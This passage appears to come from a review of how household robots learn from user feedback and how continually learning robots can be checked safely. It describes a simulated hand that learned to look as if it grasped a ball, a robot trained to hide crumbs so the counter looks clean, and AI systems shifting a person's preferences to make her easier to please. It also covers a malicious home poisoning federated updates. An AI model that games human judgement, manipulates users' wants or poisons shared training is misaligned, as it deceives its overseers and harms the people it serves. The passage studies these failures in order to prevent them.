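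Other robots' experience may well show how to prevent the next accident in Ruth's kitchen, even though those robots can't detect what happens there. If the same mug has slipped from robots in a thousand homes, the maker can compare the grips that held with those that didn't. Ruth has perhaps three drops to learn from, and she doesn't want more accidents just to find out which grip works.

The sources also depend on each other. A reward model needs a standard to judge by, and for towels and tea that standard can come from Ruth. Once she has told the robot that she folds her towels in thirds, it can include this in the instruction, and the reward model can check every towel while she is asleep. She doesn't have to repeat it unless she changes her mind. The weak results on wrong placements suggest that current models would miss many of the mistakes. Better models could detect more of them, but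 they still couldn't learn how Ruth likes her towels from videos of other people's towels.

### RECAP and π*0.6

Robots that could improve by practising alone would need fewer human corrections. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a training method developed at Physical Intelligence that combines solo practice with human corrections. The model it produces, π*0.6, is a successor to π0.5.

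The robot first attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Its prediction V is minus that number, and much lower if failure looks likely. Each step costs 1 point, so the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

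A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is making an espresso and the network predicts that 40 steps remain. Ten steps later, it predicts 25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the robot did better than expected. If it had fumbled the filter holder and the prediction had risen to 60, the advantage would have been −30. RECAP labels a movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise, then trains the policy on all the labeled movements. When the robot goes to work, it gets the instruction together with the label "positive", so training on bad attempts doesn't teach it to repeat them.

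Human corrections always get a positive label. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but the *Q-OIL* experiment showed that even experienced operators often don't.

With RECAP, π*0.6 more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. The experiments differed in how much human help they used:

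| Task | Training in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round, and 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and labelling the box |

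Practice alone was therefore enough to speed up folding and to remove a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues say that corrections help mainly with large mistakes and with solutions the robot wouldn't find by itself. They add that a person taking over is disruptive and can't do much for subtle qualities such as speed. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure what corrections added, because no task was run both with and without them. Boxes may have needed corrections, or they may be harder than shirts.

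The robot's practice also relied on people. Human raters judged each attempt, and engineers set the requirement that the collar face up. If Ruth wanted her shirts folded with the collar down, the same 1,200 attempts would have trained the robot to fold them in a way she didn't want. At one shirt a day, those attempts would also take more than three years in her home, which is a good reason to let robots practise elsewhere. Ruth could then tell the robot how she wants the shirt to look, which it can't learn from practice alone.

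### Where the claim holds and how to test it

It is largely true that the user's feedback is the most reliable source of correction for wants that differ from person to person. Other people's data can help the robot guess, and a reward model can check its work, but the evidence about what Ruth wants has to start with what she says and what she does, such as which cup she finishes. Sam's account of what she wants is also useful, but it is second-hand.

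The user's feedback is not generally the most reliable way to tell whether the robot physically succeeded. Ruth sees only some of the robot's attempts, gets tired of reporting failures and can't say which joint moved badly. A good detector can check every attempt. Where detectors still work poorly, such as on unfamiliar robots, a person's judgement is better, but that person needn't be the user.

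Relying on the user's feedback for contact safety would be dangerous. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels one metre in the two seconds that the operator in the Sirius experiments needed to react. If a contact sensor stops it within a twentieth of a second, it travels 2.5 centimetres. Ruth would probably react more slowly than a trained operator, so her correction could come too late to stop the arm from hitting her. She can reasonably ask the robot to be gentler than its engineers require, but her asking it to hurry up isn't evidence that a faster arm is safe.

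A fair comparison would use the same robot, homes and chores, and change only the source of correction. Each source would get the same amount of human time, including time technicians spend labelling data or resetting objects. Researchers would count mistakes about what the user wants, physical failures and unsafe contacts separately, because an average could hide that a source is excellent for teaching preferences but useless for preventing dropped objects. An independent reviewer would watch full recordings to count errors that nobody reported. The main result would be how many mistakes of each kind the robot makes in the following weeks.

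Wants pose a special problem because if Ruth's feedback also defines the right answer, her feedback will be the most reliable source by definition. The researchers need a separate measure, such as which of two drinks she takes when offered both on another day. They also need more trials than robot studies usually run. They would need about 58 attempts per source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 75% and 50%. That is nearly three times as many attempts as Lee and colleagues made with their toy monkey.

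## When the people teaching are mistaken or influenced

The case for trusting Ruth's feedback assumes that she reports her preferences accurately and that the robot's behaviour hasn't caused them. Most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from studies of untrained people teaching machines. The second assumption is harder to test, because a preference the robot caused can feel to Ruth like any other.

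### Sixty students and a Fetch robot

In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues asked 60 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to teach household objects to a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Each student made five laboratory visits of 20 to 30 minutes and taught the robot five new objects per visit. They put an object on the table, typed any name they liked into a tablet and saved as many pictures as they wanted. Then they typed in names and checked whether the robot pointed at the right objects, which it never had to pick up.

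The robot used one of three learning programs, each with 20 students. The table shows how often it found the right object, in per cent.

| Program | What it does with earlier objects | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains only on the newest objects | 52 | 29 | 26 |
| CBCL | Keeps a stored summary of each old object unchanged | 53 | 54 | 55 |
| Joint training | Retrains on every picture so far | 59 | 61 | 51 |

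In the researchers' tests, CBCL and joint training reached about 90% accuracy after learning 22 kinds of object. When students taught them, accuracy was little more than half, even on the first visit, when there was nothing to forget. Ayub and colleagues attribute the difference to how people teach. That is plausible, but the students also chose which objects to test, and no expert taught the same 25 objects in the same room, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to teaching.

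The names the students chose probably didn't help. The honey got 18 different names and even the banana got 5. At least 80% of the students agreed on a name for only 6 of the 25 objects. Sixteen people used one name for different objects, such as "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug, and 13 gave the same object more than one name. One person called the glue "Tom". Some people who invented such names forgot them between visits, and one had to ask the robot to find "Tom" to learn what it was.

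The robot could catch some of these problems as they arise. If Ruth calls a second, different object "cup", the robot can ask whether she wants one name for both. Ayub and colleagues also suggest letting people choose from a list of the names they have already used. The robot would have to read the list aloud to Ruth because she finds a touchscreen hard to use.

The students' technical experience made no significant difference to the robot's accuracy. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), an early report on the first 40 students, concluded that people who had programmed robots taught differently from the rest. The full study did not confirm this as a general pattern, but among students who had the forgetful program, the experienced ones saved about 11 pictures of each object on the last visit and the others about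 3. The extra pictures couldn't bring back the earlier objects, which this program forgot however well people had taught them.

Few people retaught the robot what it had forgotten. Of the 60 people, 33 retaught an object that the robot had just got wrong on the same visit, but only 11 ever retaught one from an earlier visit. A household robot therefore can't rely on its owner to refresh old skills and needs replay or some other protection against forgetting.

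The students did notice the forgetting. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), a separate analysis of questionnaires from the same experiment, found that students' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, competence and usability fell over the visits if it forgot, while their ratings of how demanding it was to teach stayed the same. In the interviews, 22 of the 28 remarks about forgetfulness came from the group with the forgetful program. One student wondered whether the robot or its teacher was at fault. Ruth might well blame herself and stop correcting a robot that she believes she has taught badly.

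Remembering everything also had a drawback. The group with joint training spoke less warmly about the robot than the group with CBCL, and Ayub and colleagues suspect this was because joint training took longer on each visit. Complaints about unreliability were about equally common in all three groups. Many students thought such a robot could help older or disabled people, often their own grandparents, but the oldest participant was 37.

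### Care providers in a home

Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology have designed a study with more suitable teachers. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* describes a plan to recruit people who look after older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, and who have no background in robotics or computer science. These caregivers will teach a pair of robot arms by moving them through each task in the university's Aware Home, a house built for research. The August 2026 paper reports no results.

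The study has three visits:

1. The participant practises dividing a task into short skills, then watches videos of how an expert divides and teaches it.
2. The participant teaches new tasks and gets feedback. A language model comments on the plan, and the participant can watch the learned movements in augmented reality or on the real arms.
3. The participant chooses and teaches tasks of their own, with the same feedback.

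A second group will skip the first visit so the researchers can see whether the early training helps. They will measure how much of each task the robot completes, as well as usability, trust and workload. They will also compare how well people think the robot did with how well it really did. This comparison bears most directly on whether people are reliable teachers, because someone who overrates the robot will stop teaching too soon. The researchers will learn more about Sam as a teacher than about Ruth, since the participants give care rather than receive it and must be able to move the arms.

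### Noisy and late signals

Even hasty feedback can be useful if there is enough of it. Suhr and Artzi showed this (*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, 2022) in CerealBar, a simulated game in which two players collect matching cards. A person led by typing instructions to the second player, which a program controlled. The leader could press a button for "good" or "bad" at any time while the program moved. The program was first trained on recordings of people playing together. After each of the first ten rounds of games, the researchers retrained it on all the data so far.

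To learn from a button press, the program has to know which action the person meant. Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds for human reaction time and gave action i the reward

rᵢ = sign of Σ fⱼ, over all presses j with tᵢ < tⱼ − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁,

where fⱼ is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", tⱼ is the time of the press, and tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ are the times when this action and the next one began. Suppose a robot starts to lift Ruth's cup at 0 seconds and to turn at 1 second, and she presses "bad" at 1.1 seconds. The corrected time is 0.9, so the lift gets the blame. But if her stiffness delays her by a whole second, and she is objecting to the turn, her press comes at 2.2 seconds or later. By then the robot may have started on something else. The delay would have to fit the person, and for Ruth perhaps also the time of day.

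Only about 63% of actions got direct feedback, so an action without any took the reward of the next action that had some, if there was one within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 7% of rewards were wrong.

Over 11 rounds, the share of instructions that the program carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Random mistakes do limited harm in such a large dataset. If an action deserves a reward of +1 and 7% of its rewards have the wrong sign, its average reward is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, so training still pushes in the right direction, but a little more weakly.

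Some of the gain came from people adapting to the program. Suhr and Artzi had the first program play again alongside the last one, without telling the leaders which was which. The first program now succeeded 70.4% of the time, 3.7 points more than when it was new, and the last one succeeded 83.6% of the time. The first program had not changed, so the leaders must have learned to give it instructions it could follow. They had also begun to ask for less at once, and the share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. The researchers attribute roughly a fifth of the improvement to such adaptation.

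In a second experiment, they removed all negative feedback from one version's training data. By the fourth round, that version was at 76.8%, while a version that learned from both kinds was at 81.0%. A person who praises the robot's successes but politely says nothing about its failures is therefore a less useful teacher than one who also complains.

There is little reason to expect the same gain in a kitchen. The program could only step, turn and stop, and a bad move lost the players some points. The leaders were paid workers who had passed a quiz on the game, and they gave 46,573 instructions in all. At 20 instructions a day, Ruth would need more than six years to give as many, so the robot's maker would have to combine feedback from many homes.

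### Judging by appearance

More data doesn't help when people make the same mistake every time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people compare short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball. People saw the scene from one angle and couldn't judge depth, so they preferred those clips. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

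Lang and colleagues worked out a general theory of such cases in 2024. They assume that a person who sees only part of what happened fills in the rest from her beliefs, and judges the robot by the result. Training then maximises

J(seen) = Σ P(o | policy) · E[value | o],

where o is what the person sees and E[value | o] is how good she believes the outcome is after seeing it. The aim was to maximise the true value, and the policy that is best by one measure may be poor by the other.

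Suppose Ruth can see the kitchen counter from her chair. The robot can either give it a quick wipe that pushes the crumbs behind the toaster or clean it thoroughly, which sometimes leaves wet streaks. Ruth is 90% sure the counter is clean when it shines and 20% sure when it has streaks.

| | Quick wipe | Thorough cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Really clean | 30% | 95% |
| Shines when seen from the chair | 100% | 90% |
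| Ruth's average confidence that it is clean | 90% | 83% |

If the robot trains on Ruth's verdicts, it will learn the quick wipe. The training reinforces whatever she approves of, so the robot needs no intention to deceive her. Each further month of honest feedback from the same chair will strengthen the habit.

Lang and colleagues proved that when training of this kind settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, the robot does at least one of two things compared with the best policy. It makes people overestimate its work more, as with the quick wipe, or it gives up real value so that they underestimate its work less. A robot does the second when it goes over a clean patch again in front of Ruth, which correctly reassures her that the counter is clean but lets her toast get cold.

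The simplest remedy is to let her see more. Sam could move the toaster before either of them judges the work, or the robot could wipe the counter with a white cloth and show her the cloth. The robot can also treat "looks good" from the chair as evidence about only the front of the counter, since that is all she can see from there. Lang and colleagues show that a correct model of what a person can see is sometimes enough to recover what they value from their feedback, but not when different values would lead to the same feedback. For example, if nobody ever looks behind the toaster, their feedback can't show whether the robot cleans there.

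After the robot has cut up raw chicken, people can't see whether the counter is safe, even up close. The robot should therefore follow a fixed hygiene procedure, even if the counter looks clean and its owners are happy with a shorter procedure.

### Should the robot always obey?

People also give orders they don't mean. If Ruth, half asleep, tells the robot to leave the milk out when she meant to have it put away, a robot that knows her habits could serve her better by putting it in the fridge. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this idea mathematically.

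In the model, the person knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. She gives an order in each situation, and the robot either follows it or does something else. She usually orders what is best for her but sometimes slips, as in inverse reward design:

P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / k),

where Q(a) is how good action a would be for her and k is how erratic she is, the inverse of the earlier β. The robot estimates her wants from all her orders so far and then does what is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues measure the benefit as the autonomy advantage,

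Δ = E[value of what the robot does − value of what she ordered].

Suppose putting the milk away is worth 1 to Ruth, leaving it out is worth 0, and k is 0.5. She then gives the right order 88% of the time, so a robot that always obeys is also right 88% of the time. Another robot weighs all her past orders. After nine orders to put the milk away and one to leave it out, it calculates odds of nearly nine million to one that she wants it in the fridge. It then puts the milk away every time, and gains an average of 0.12 per order over the obedient robot by disobeying her mistaken orders.

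Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain over one that always obeys, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

All of this depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose Ruth tells the robot to leave the milk out because Sam needs it at room temperature for his dough. The robot's model includes how long milk keeps but nothing about baking, so the robot takes her order for a mistake and puts the milk back in the fridge. In the researchers' simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards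 obedience and still got the full benefit in the end. A maker who is unsure what matters to people in kitchens should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

A wrong estimate of k, how erratic the person is, can do less damage. One kind of robot in the study infers the preferences that make the person's past orders most probable. If it is wrong about k, its estimates of how much each thing matters all grow or shrink in proportion, so its ranking of the options stays the same. This would suit Ruth, who is clearer at some hours than at others. The robot that is best in theory also relies on prior assumptions about her, so a wrong k can change what it does.

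Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether a person with those preferences would have chosen that action. If the check often fails, no preferences in the model can explain some of the orders, so the robot should keep obeying. Otherwise it can start to use its own judgement. In the simulation, robots that made this check did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

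The check only works when there are more than two actions to choose from, though. If the milk can only go in the fridge or stay on the counter, the robot can always explain an order to leave it out by assuming that Ruth likes sour milk.

The model also treats wants as fixed, which is a more serious problem for a household. If Ruth has ordered tea 300 times and then asks for coffee, the robot will treat the request as a slip and bring her tea. Discounting her old orders would help, but real slips would then mislead the robot more easily, as they would if it discounted her old answers.

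Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Their robot can only obey or depart from the order, but a kitchen robot can also ask about it. If Ruth tells it to leave the milk out, it can ask, "Shall I really leave the milk out?" She can answer in a second, whether she misspoke, wants the milk for baking or has changed her mind. If she doesn't answer, the robot can obey, because an hour on the counter will hardly hurt the milk. If she tells it to turn on the hob and a tea towel is lying there, it should move the towel first or wait, because a mistaken delay does much less harm than a fire.

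### A robot that changes what Ruth wants

So far Ruth's wants have been her own, even when she expressed them badly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI system's actions can also change what a person wants. Their model describes the person's state of mind by θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same breakfast can get different scores from the same person at different times. The transition rule

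T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and her state of mind from θ to θ′. The difficulty is to decide which θ should do the scoring.

Suppose Ruth loves porridge. The robot often burns it, so on average a porridge morning is worth 6 points to her. Cold cereal, which the robot never gets wrong, is worth 2. But after five mornings of cereal in a row she gets used to it, and from then on cereal is worth 9 and porridge 3. The robot is planning 30 mornings and considers making porridge every day or cereal every day. If it makes porridge every day, her tastes stay as they were.

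| Which wants do the scoring | Porridge every day | Cereal every day |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier wants, from before the first morning | 30 × 6 = 180 | 30 × 2 = 60 |
| Her present wants, each morning by that morning's taste | 30 × 6 = 180 | 5 × 2 + 25 × 9 = 235 |
| Her later wants, as they are at the end | 30 × 6 = 180 | 30 × 9 = 270 |

Porridge is the better choice only by the standard of what Ruth wanted earlier. By either of the other standards, the robot should serve what is easy until she comes to want it. Her feedback will then be honest and accurate, and it will confirm that the robot is doing well. Training the robot for the highest total over a month or more is enough to make it change her tastes, even if nobody programs it to.

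Makers choose between these standards, perhaps without noticing, whenever they decide how to collect feedback. If Ruth rates every breakfast and the robot maximises the total, it serves her present wants. If she rates her satisfaction with the whole month at its end, and the robot maximises that rating, it serves her later wants. If the maker trains a reward model on her feedback at installation and never updates it, the robot will serve her earlier wants for as long as she owns it.

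Carroll and colleagues object to judging the robot by her present wants, even though she is the one who eats the breakfast, because that standard gives the robot a reason to make her easier to please. They prove for a simple class of cases that if a changed person can be kept more satisfied in the long run than an unchanged one, a robot that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing her.

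The argument for judging the robot by Ruth's later wants is that people often judge better in hindsight. If the robot had talked her into daily hand exercises that she hated at first, she might be glad of it a month later. But this standard leaves the robot even freer to influence her, because what she felt along the way no longer counts. In the table, the first five mornings of cereal score 9 points each, even though she disliked them.

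Judging the robot by what Ruth wanted earlier would keep it making porridge, and people sometimes ask to be held to their earlier wants. Ruth might tell the robot in January not to bring her biscuits in the evening, whatever she says later. Carroll and colleagues open with a similar case, in which a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later wants it to order fast food. But under the same standard, the robot would also keep making porridge after Ruth had tired of it for good reasons of her own. If her wants began to change, the standard could even reward the robot for steering her back, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Periodic updates to the reward model may not solve the problem, since a person whose wants are locked in will just confirm them.

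A robot that serves a person's earlier wants can also make her unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet and his AI assistant motivates him to become one. If the assistant serves his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him even after he finds that he hates the life.

### Ways to limit the influence

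One remedy is to have the robot plan less far ahead. In Ruth's case, cereal comes out ahead only from the twelfth morning (73 points against 72), so a robot that planned for a week would stay with porridge. Carroll and colleagues warn that short plans also create problems, because some kinds of influence earn reward at once and do harm later. A robot that looked only one morning ahead might put more and more sugar in the porridge, since each spoonful pleases Ruth today. A robot that planned further ahead could take into account that she will soon find anything less sweet disappointing.

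Another remedy, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is to accept a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no robot, in every state of mind they could reach. Suppose that without the robot, Sam would make toast, which is worth 4 points a morning to Ruth whatever her tastes, or 120 over the month. Porridge every day fails the test because Ruth would give it only 90 if she had got used to cereal. Cereal every day also fails because she would give it only 60 if she loved porridge. Serving porridge on 15 to 25 mornings and cereal on the rest passes in both cases. With 15 porridge mornings, for example, the total is 120 if she loves porridge and 180 if she has got used to cereal.

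This standard is often too cautious to be useful. If Sam's toast were worth 6 points instead of 4, no mixture would pass, and the robot would have to leave breakfast to Sam. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards in all, including judging by the wants a person would have developed without the AI system. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or ruled out too much, even though the paper's model assumes full knowledge of how the person's wants change, which no household robot has.

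The mathematics also can't show whether a particular influence is bad. If the robot had got Ruth to walk round the garden instead of eating cereal, and she had disliked it for five days and then enjoyed it, the numbers could be the same. Most people would be pleased with the robot for getting her to walk. They would object to the cereal because the robot chose it for its own convenience and Ruth never agreed to the change. Ruth should judge which influences are acceptable for as long as she can. She could decide in advance that the robot may encourage her to walk but should offer porridge at least once a week. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express people's wishes about how their preferences may change, though in a home these may be the most useful wishes for the robot to know.

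Their cases are small invented examples, and they tested no robots. As signs of such influence in existing systems, they cite clickbait and language models that flatter users. The CerealBar leaders are a milder example. They learned to ask for what the program could do, probably because they had come to expect less of it rather than because their wants had changed.

Ruth's requests could change in the same way. If the robot keeps burning her porridge, she may ask for cereal every morning even though she still likes porridge better. A robot that learns only from her requests will mistake this for a change of taste. Keeping a record of what it had offered and what had gone wrong just before the change would help it tell the difference. It would also help to see what she chooses on a Sunday when Sam cooks and offers her both. Choosing porridge would suggest that she still prefers it, and that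 the robot should learn to stir it so it doesn't burn.

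## Checking a robot that keeps changing

When a robot learns to stir porridge without burning it, its weights change, so last week's safety test was done on a slightly different robot. Suppose the maker has watched it carry a full kettle 300 times without a spill. A robot that spilled on 1% of trips would complete 300 without a spill only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the maker can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But this evidence applies only to the weights that were tested. After an update, the maker has to repeat the trips or have a good reason to think that the change couldn't have affected how the robot carries a kettle. At two minutes per trip, 300 trips take ten hours, which is too long for a robot that updates itself every night.

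Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose checking each update as well as the robot. They define an admissible region, C(s), which contains the updates that meet the safety requirements for a robot in its current state s. The robot may adopt only updates in this region. In practice, five layers of checks determine whether an update qualifies, starting with the least demanding. The third layer is the survey's own proposal, and the other four draw on existing research.

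### From "faster with the kettle" to a new version

Ruth is tired of waiting for her tea and tells the robot, "Faster with the kettle." She could mean filling it, carrying it or pouring, so the robot asks, and she says carrying. The robot has been carrying the kettle at 0.2 metres per second. It prepares a candidate version that carries it at 0.3 and keeps using the current version in the meantime. The change is easiest to inspect and undo if it is one stored number or a small added module.

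The first check on a candidate is a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the robot from its present state. A harmful change should then be small enough to notice and reverse. If the robot now carries a kettle at 0.2 metres per second and the limit is 0.05, one update can raise the speed only to 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues want this limit to tighten when the robot is uncertain. After a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the robot should make only small corrections to its grasp until it has more experience with the new part. But small changes can add up, as six updates of 0.05 would raise the kettle's speed from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second, and each would pass the check. The maker should therefore compare every candidate with the last version that had a full safety test, as well as with the previous version.

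Next, the maker runs the candidate in a simulator or a learned world model. It might make 1,000 trips past a simulated Ruth who sometimes reaches for her cup. The result is only as reliable as the simulator, which gets less accurate as the robot's body wears. If the simulator assumes fresh rubber on the gripper but the real pads are smooth, a trip that looks safe in simulation may end with the robot dropping the kettle. The maker can also run the candidate on stored recordings from the real kitchen. This shows what it would do in scenes the old version produced, but not how Ruth would react to a faster arm.

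The third layer protects abilities that matter for safety, such as stopping for a hand, keeping the spout upright and letting go on command. An update must not make any of them worse, even if it improves the robot on average. Nguyen and colleagues call this requirement monotonicity. They know of no existing humanoid system that explicitly enforces it, so catastrophic forgetting could erase a rarely used safety behaviour and no check would block the update.

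One difficulty is that a reliable check takes many tests. Suppose the robot stops for a hand 99% of the time, and the maker tests each candidate 100 times and rejects it after a single failure. A candidate as good as the current version will be rejected 63% of the time, while one that stops only 97% of the time will still pass about one time in twenty. With 1,000 tests and up to 17 failures allowed, each of these errors would happen less than 2% of the time. But few people will hold out a hand 1,000 times for every update, so most of the tests would have to be run in simulation, which is not fully accurate.

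The fourth layer compares the update with what people intended. Ruth wanted her tea sooner, and the robot could achieve that by putting the kettle on five minutes earlier, without changing its speed. This check matters more when a robot invents its own practice goals, because people may never have looked at them.

If Ruth still wants a faster kettle, the robot can try the candidate with cold water while Sam watches, and then with hot water for a week. The fifth layer keeps people in charge throughout. They can pause learning, restore an earlier version, lock parts that learning must not change, and approve each update. Andriella and colleagues write that this kind of involvement can preserve a person's autonomy and make the system more transparent, but can also slow it down. They cite a study in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, and another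 in which people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker after the device had failed. If Ruth reacts the same way, she will approve updates more readily over the months, whether or not they are safe. Each update should therefore have to pass the tests as well as get her approval.

### Limits that learning can't change

A separate controller should cap speed and force, whatever the policy has learned. It sits between the policy and the motors and applies

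v(motor) = min(v(policy), v(max)).

Suppose v(max) is 0.25 metres per second whenever the robot carries hot liquid within a metre of a person. If the robot takes 0.05 seconds to react and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the kettle travels another 4.4 centimetres before it stops. At 0.3 metres per second, it would travel 6 centimetres. The robot can carry the kettle faster across the empty kitchen, as Ruth prefers, but not when it is within a metre of her.

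Developers can also build limits into the training. Nguyen and colleagues used a method called CBF-RL to train a humanoid to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate safety filter at run time. This may work well for a fixed policy, but in a robot that keeps learning, a later update could weaken those limits, whereas it couldn't affect a controller kept outside the learning process.

But the controller protects only against what it measures. A robot could slowly pour boiling water over Ruth's hand without exceeding the speed or force limit, so the protected abilities still need their own tests.

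### Going back

When the robot adopts the faster version, it should save the old one, along with Ruth's remark, the change and the test results. If the robot spills something on Thursday, Sam can tell it to return to the old version. A small module takes up so little storage that the robot can keep dozens of earlier versions.

Going back restores the software but not the circumstances in which it worked. If Ruth has bought a new kettle since, last week's version has never handled it. Unless the robot also saves versions of its preference notes, the past week's notes remain and need checking too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of software agents that could gradually become less safe as they accumulated memories they had made themselves, even when they ran on strong models. If the spill scalded Ruth, going back prevents another spill but does not undo the injury.

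### Four measures of a changing robot

A test at a single moment says little about how a robot copes with change, and can even reward it for avoiding difficulties. A robot that stopped offering porridge because it burns it would get a better breakfast score. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures that follow the robot over time:

- The adaptation rate is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of update periods the robot needs after a change to get back to within a fraction ε of its earlier performance.
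- The transient cost is the performance it loses on the way, Σ (u(before) − u(δ)), summed over the periods δ from 0 to Δ.
- The forgetting rate is the average, over all the skills it had mastered, of its best past success rate minus its present one.
- The safety-regression rate is the share of periods in which the robot is outside the admissible region.

Suppose Ruth's robot updates once a week and gets 90% of breakfasts right. Then she buys a heavier kettle. The robot gets 50% right in the first week, then 65%, 80% and 87% in the next three weeks. With ε at 5%, it has recovered once it reaches 85.5%, so Δ is 3. Over the same month, its success rate falls from 92% to 91% on porridge and from 85% to 83% on the dishes. In tests in the fourth week, it stops for a hand in 94% of cases, down from 100%, which puts it outside the region.

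| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 per week |
| Transient cost | 40 + 25 + 10 + 3 | 78 points, or about 5.5 extra bad breakfasts |
| Forgetting rate | (1 + 2 + 6) ÷ 3 | 3 points |
| Safety-regression rate | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |

A forgetting rate of 3 points is small, but one of the three skills keeps Ruth from being hit. The safety-regression rate includes the loss of that skill but doesn't measure its size. It would be 25% whether the robot stopped for a hand in 94% of cases or in 40%. If the maker calculates this rate with the same tests it uses to approve updates, the rate will also exclude any fault those tests miss, so an independent set of tests would be better.

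The adaptation rate has a different weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A slow recovery may mean that the robot learns badly or that the new kettle is awkward to hold. Giving the same kettle to several robots would help show which is true. No benchmark does this yet for humanoids that learn in use, though the survey argues that most of the parts for such a benchmark already exist.

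### Learning in one home or across many

Ruth's robot could learn only from what happens in her home, or its maker could pool experience from all its customers and send everyone the same update. Pooling gathers examples of rare events much faster. If a robot drops a full kettle once in 200 days, collecting 100 examples takes 55 years in one home and two days across 10,000 homes. Ruth's own home is still the better source for learning about her bed in its alcove.

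Pooling also makes thorough testing practical. The maker can test an update once, on 300 kettle trips, and send it to 10,000 homes. If each robot learned separately, the same evidence would take 3 million trips. But an error that the tests miss reaches every kitchen, while a mistake that Ruth's robot learns at home stays there. A gradual release reduces the danger. Suppose an update causes one extra spill per 500 breakfasts, and 100 homes get it a week before the rest. At one breakfast a day, the chance of at least one extra spill that week is about 75%. If somebody reports it and the maker recognises the cause, the maker can stop the update before it reaches the other 9,900 homes.

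Pooling reduces privacy, because in its simplest form recordings leave the home. 1X and Tau Robotics both train their models on recordings of people steering their robots, and Tau keeps its recordings indefinitely. Andriella and colleagues point out that privacy is harder to protect with a robot than with a computer, because the robot moves around in the same space as the person. A robot that makes the bed has to see the bedroom, which a fixed camera in the kitchen never does. 1X promises to blur people, but that doesn't hide Ruth's pill boxes or when she needs help. If she later asks the maker to delete the video, the weights trained on it will still be in use.

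Federated learning avoids sending the video. Each robot trains at home and sends the maker only the changes in its weights, which the maker averages and sends to all the robots. This improves privacy, but the changes can still reveal something about the recordings, and each robot needs enough computing power to train at home.

Averaging the changes from every home also lets one malicious teacher alter other people's robots. Suppose 99 homes send a change of +0.01 for some weight and an attacker sends −100. The average is about −0.99, so one home has overridden the other 99. The maker can cap the size of each home's change, or use the median, which here is +0.01. But if 10 homes in 100 include someone like Ruth, whose tremor means the robot needs to hand over a cup more slowly, the changes from those ten homes can have no effect on the median.

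If a robot learns only from its own household, a malicious teacher can't affect robots in other homes but can still harm someone in that one. A relative who wanted to control Ruth could teach the robot not to bring her the phone, and no data from other homes would dilute the lesson. The robot therefore needs rules about who may teach it what, and Ruth needs a way to see what others have taught it. It seems best to pool what robots learn about physical skills, such as gripping a kettle, and to keep what they learn about preferences and household oddities, such as the alcove, in each home.

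### The EU Machinery Regulation

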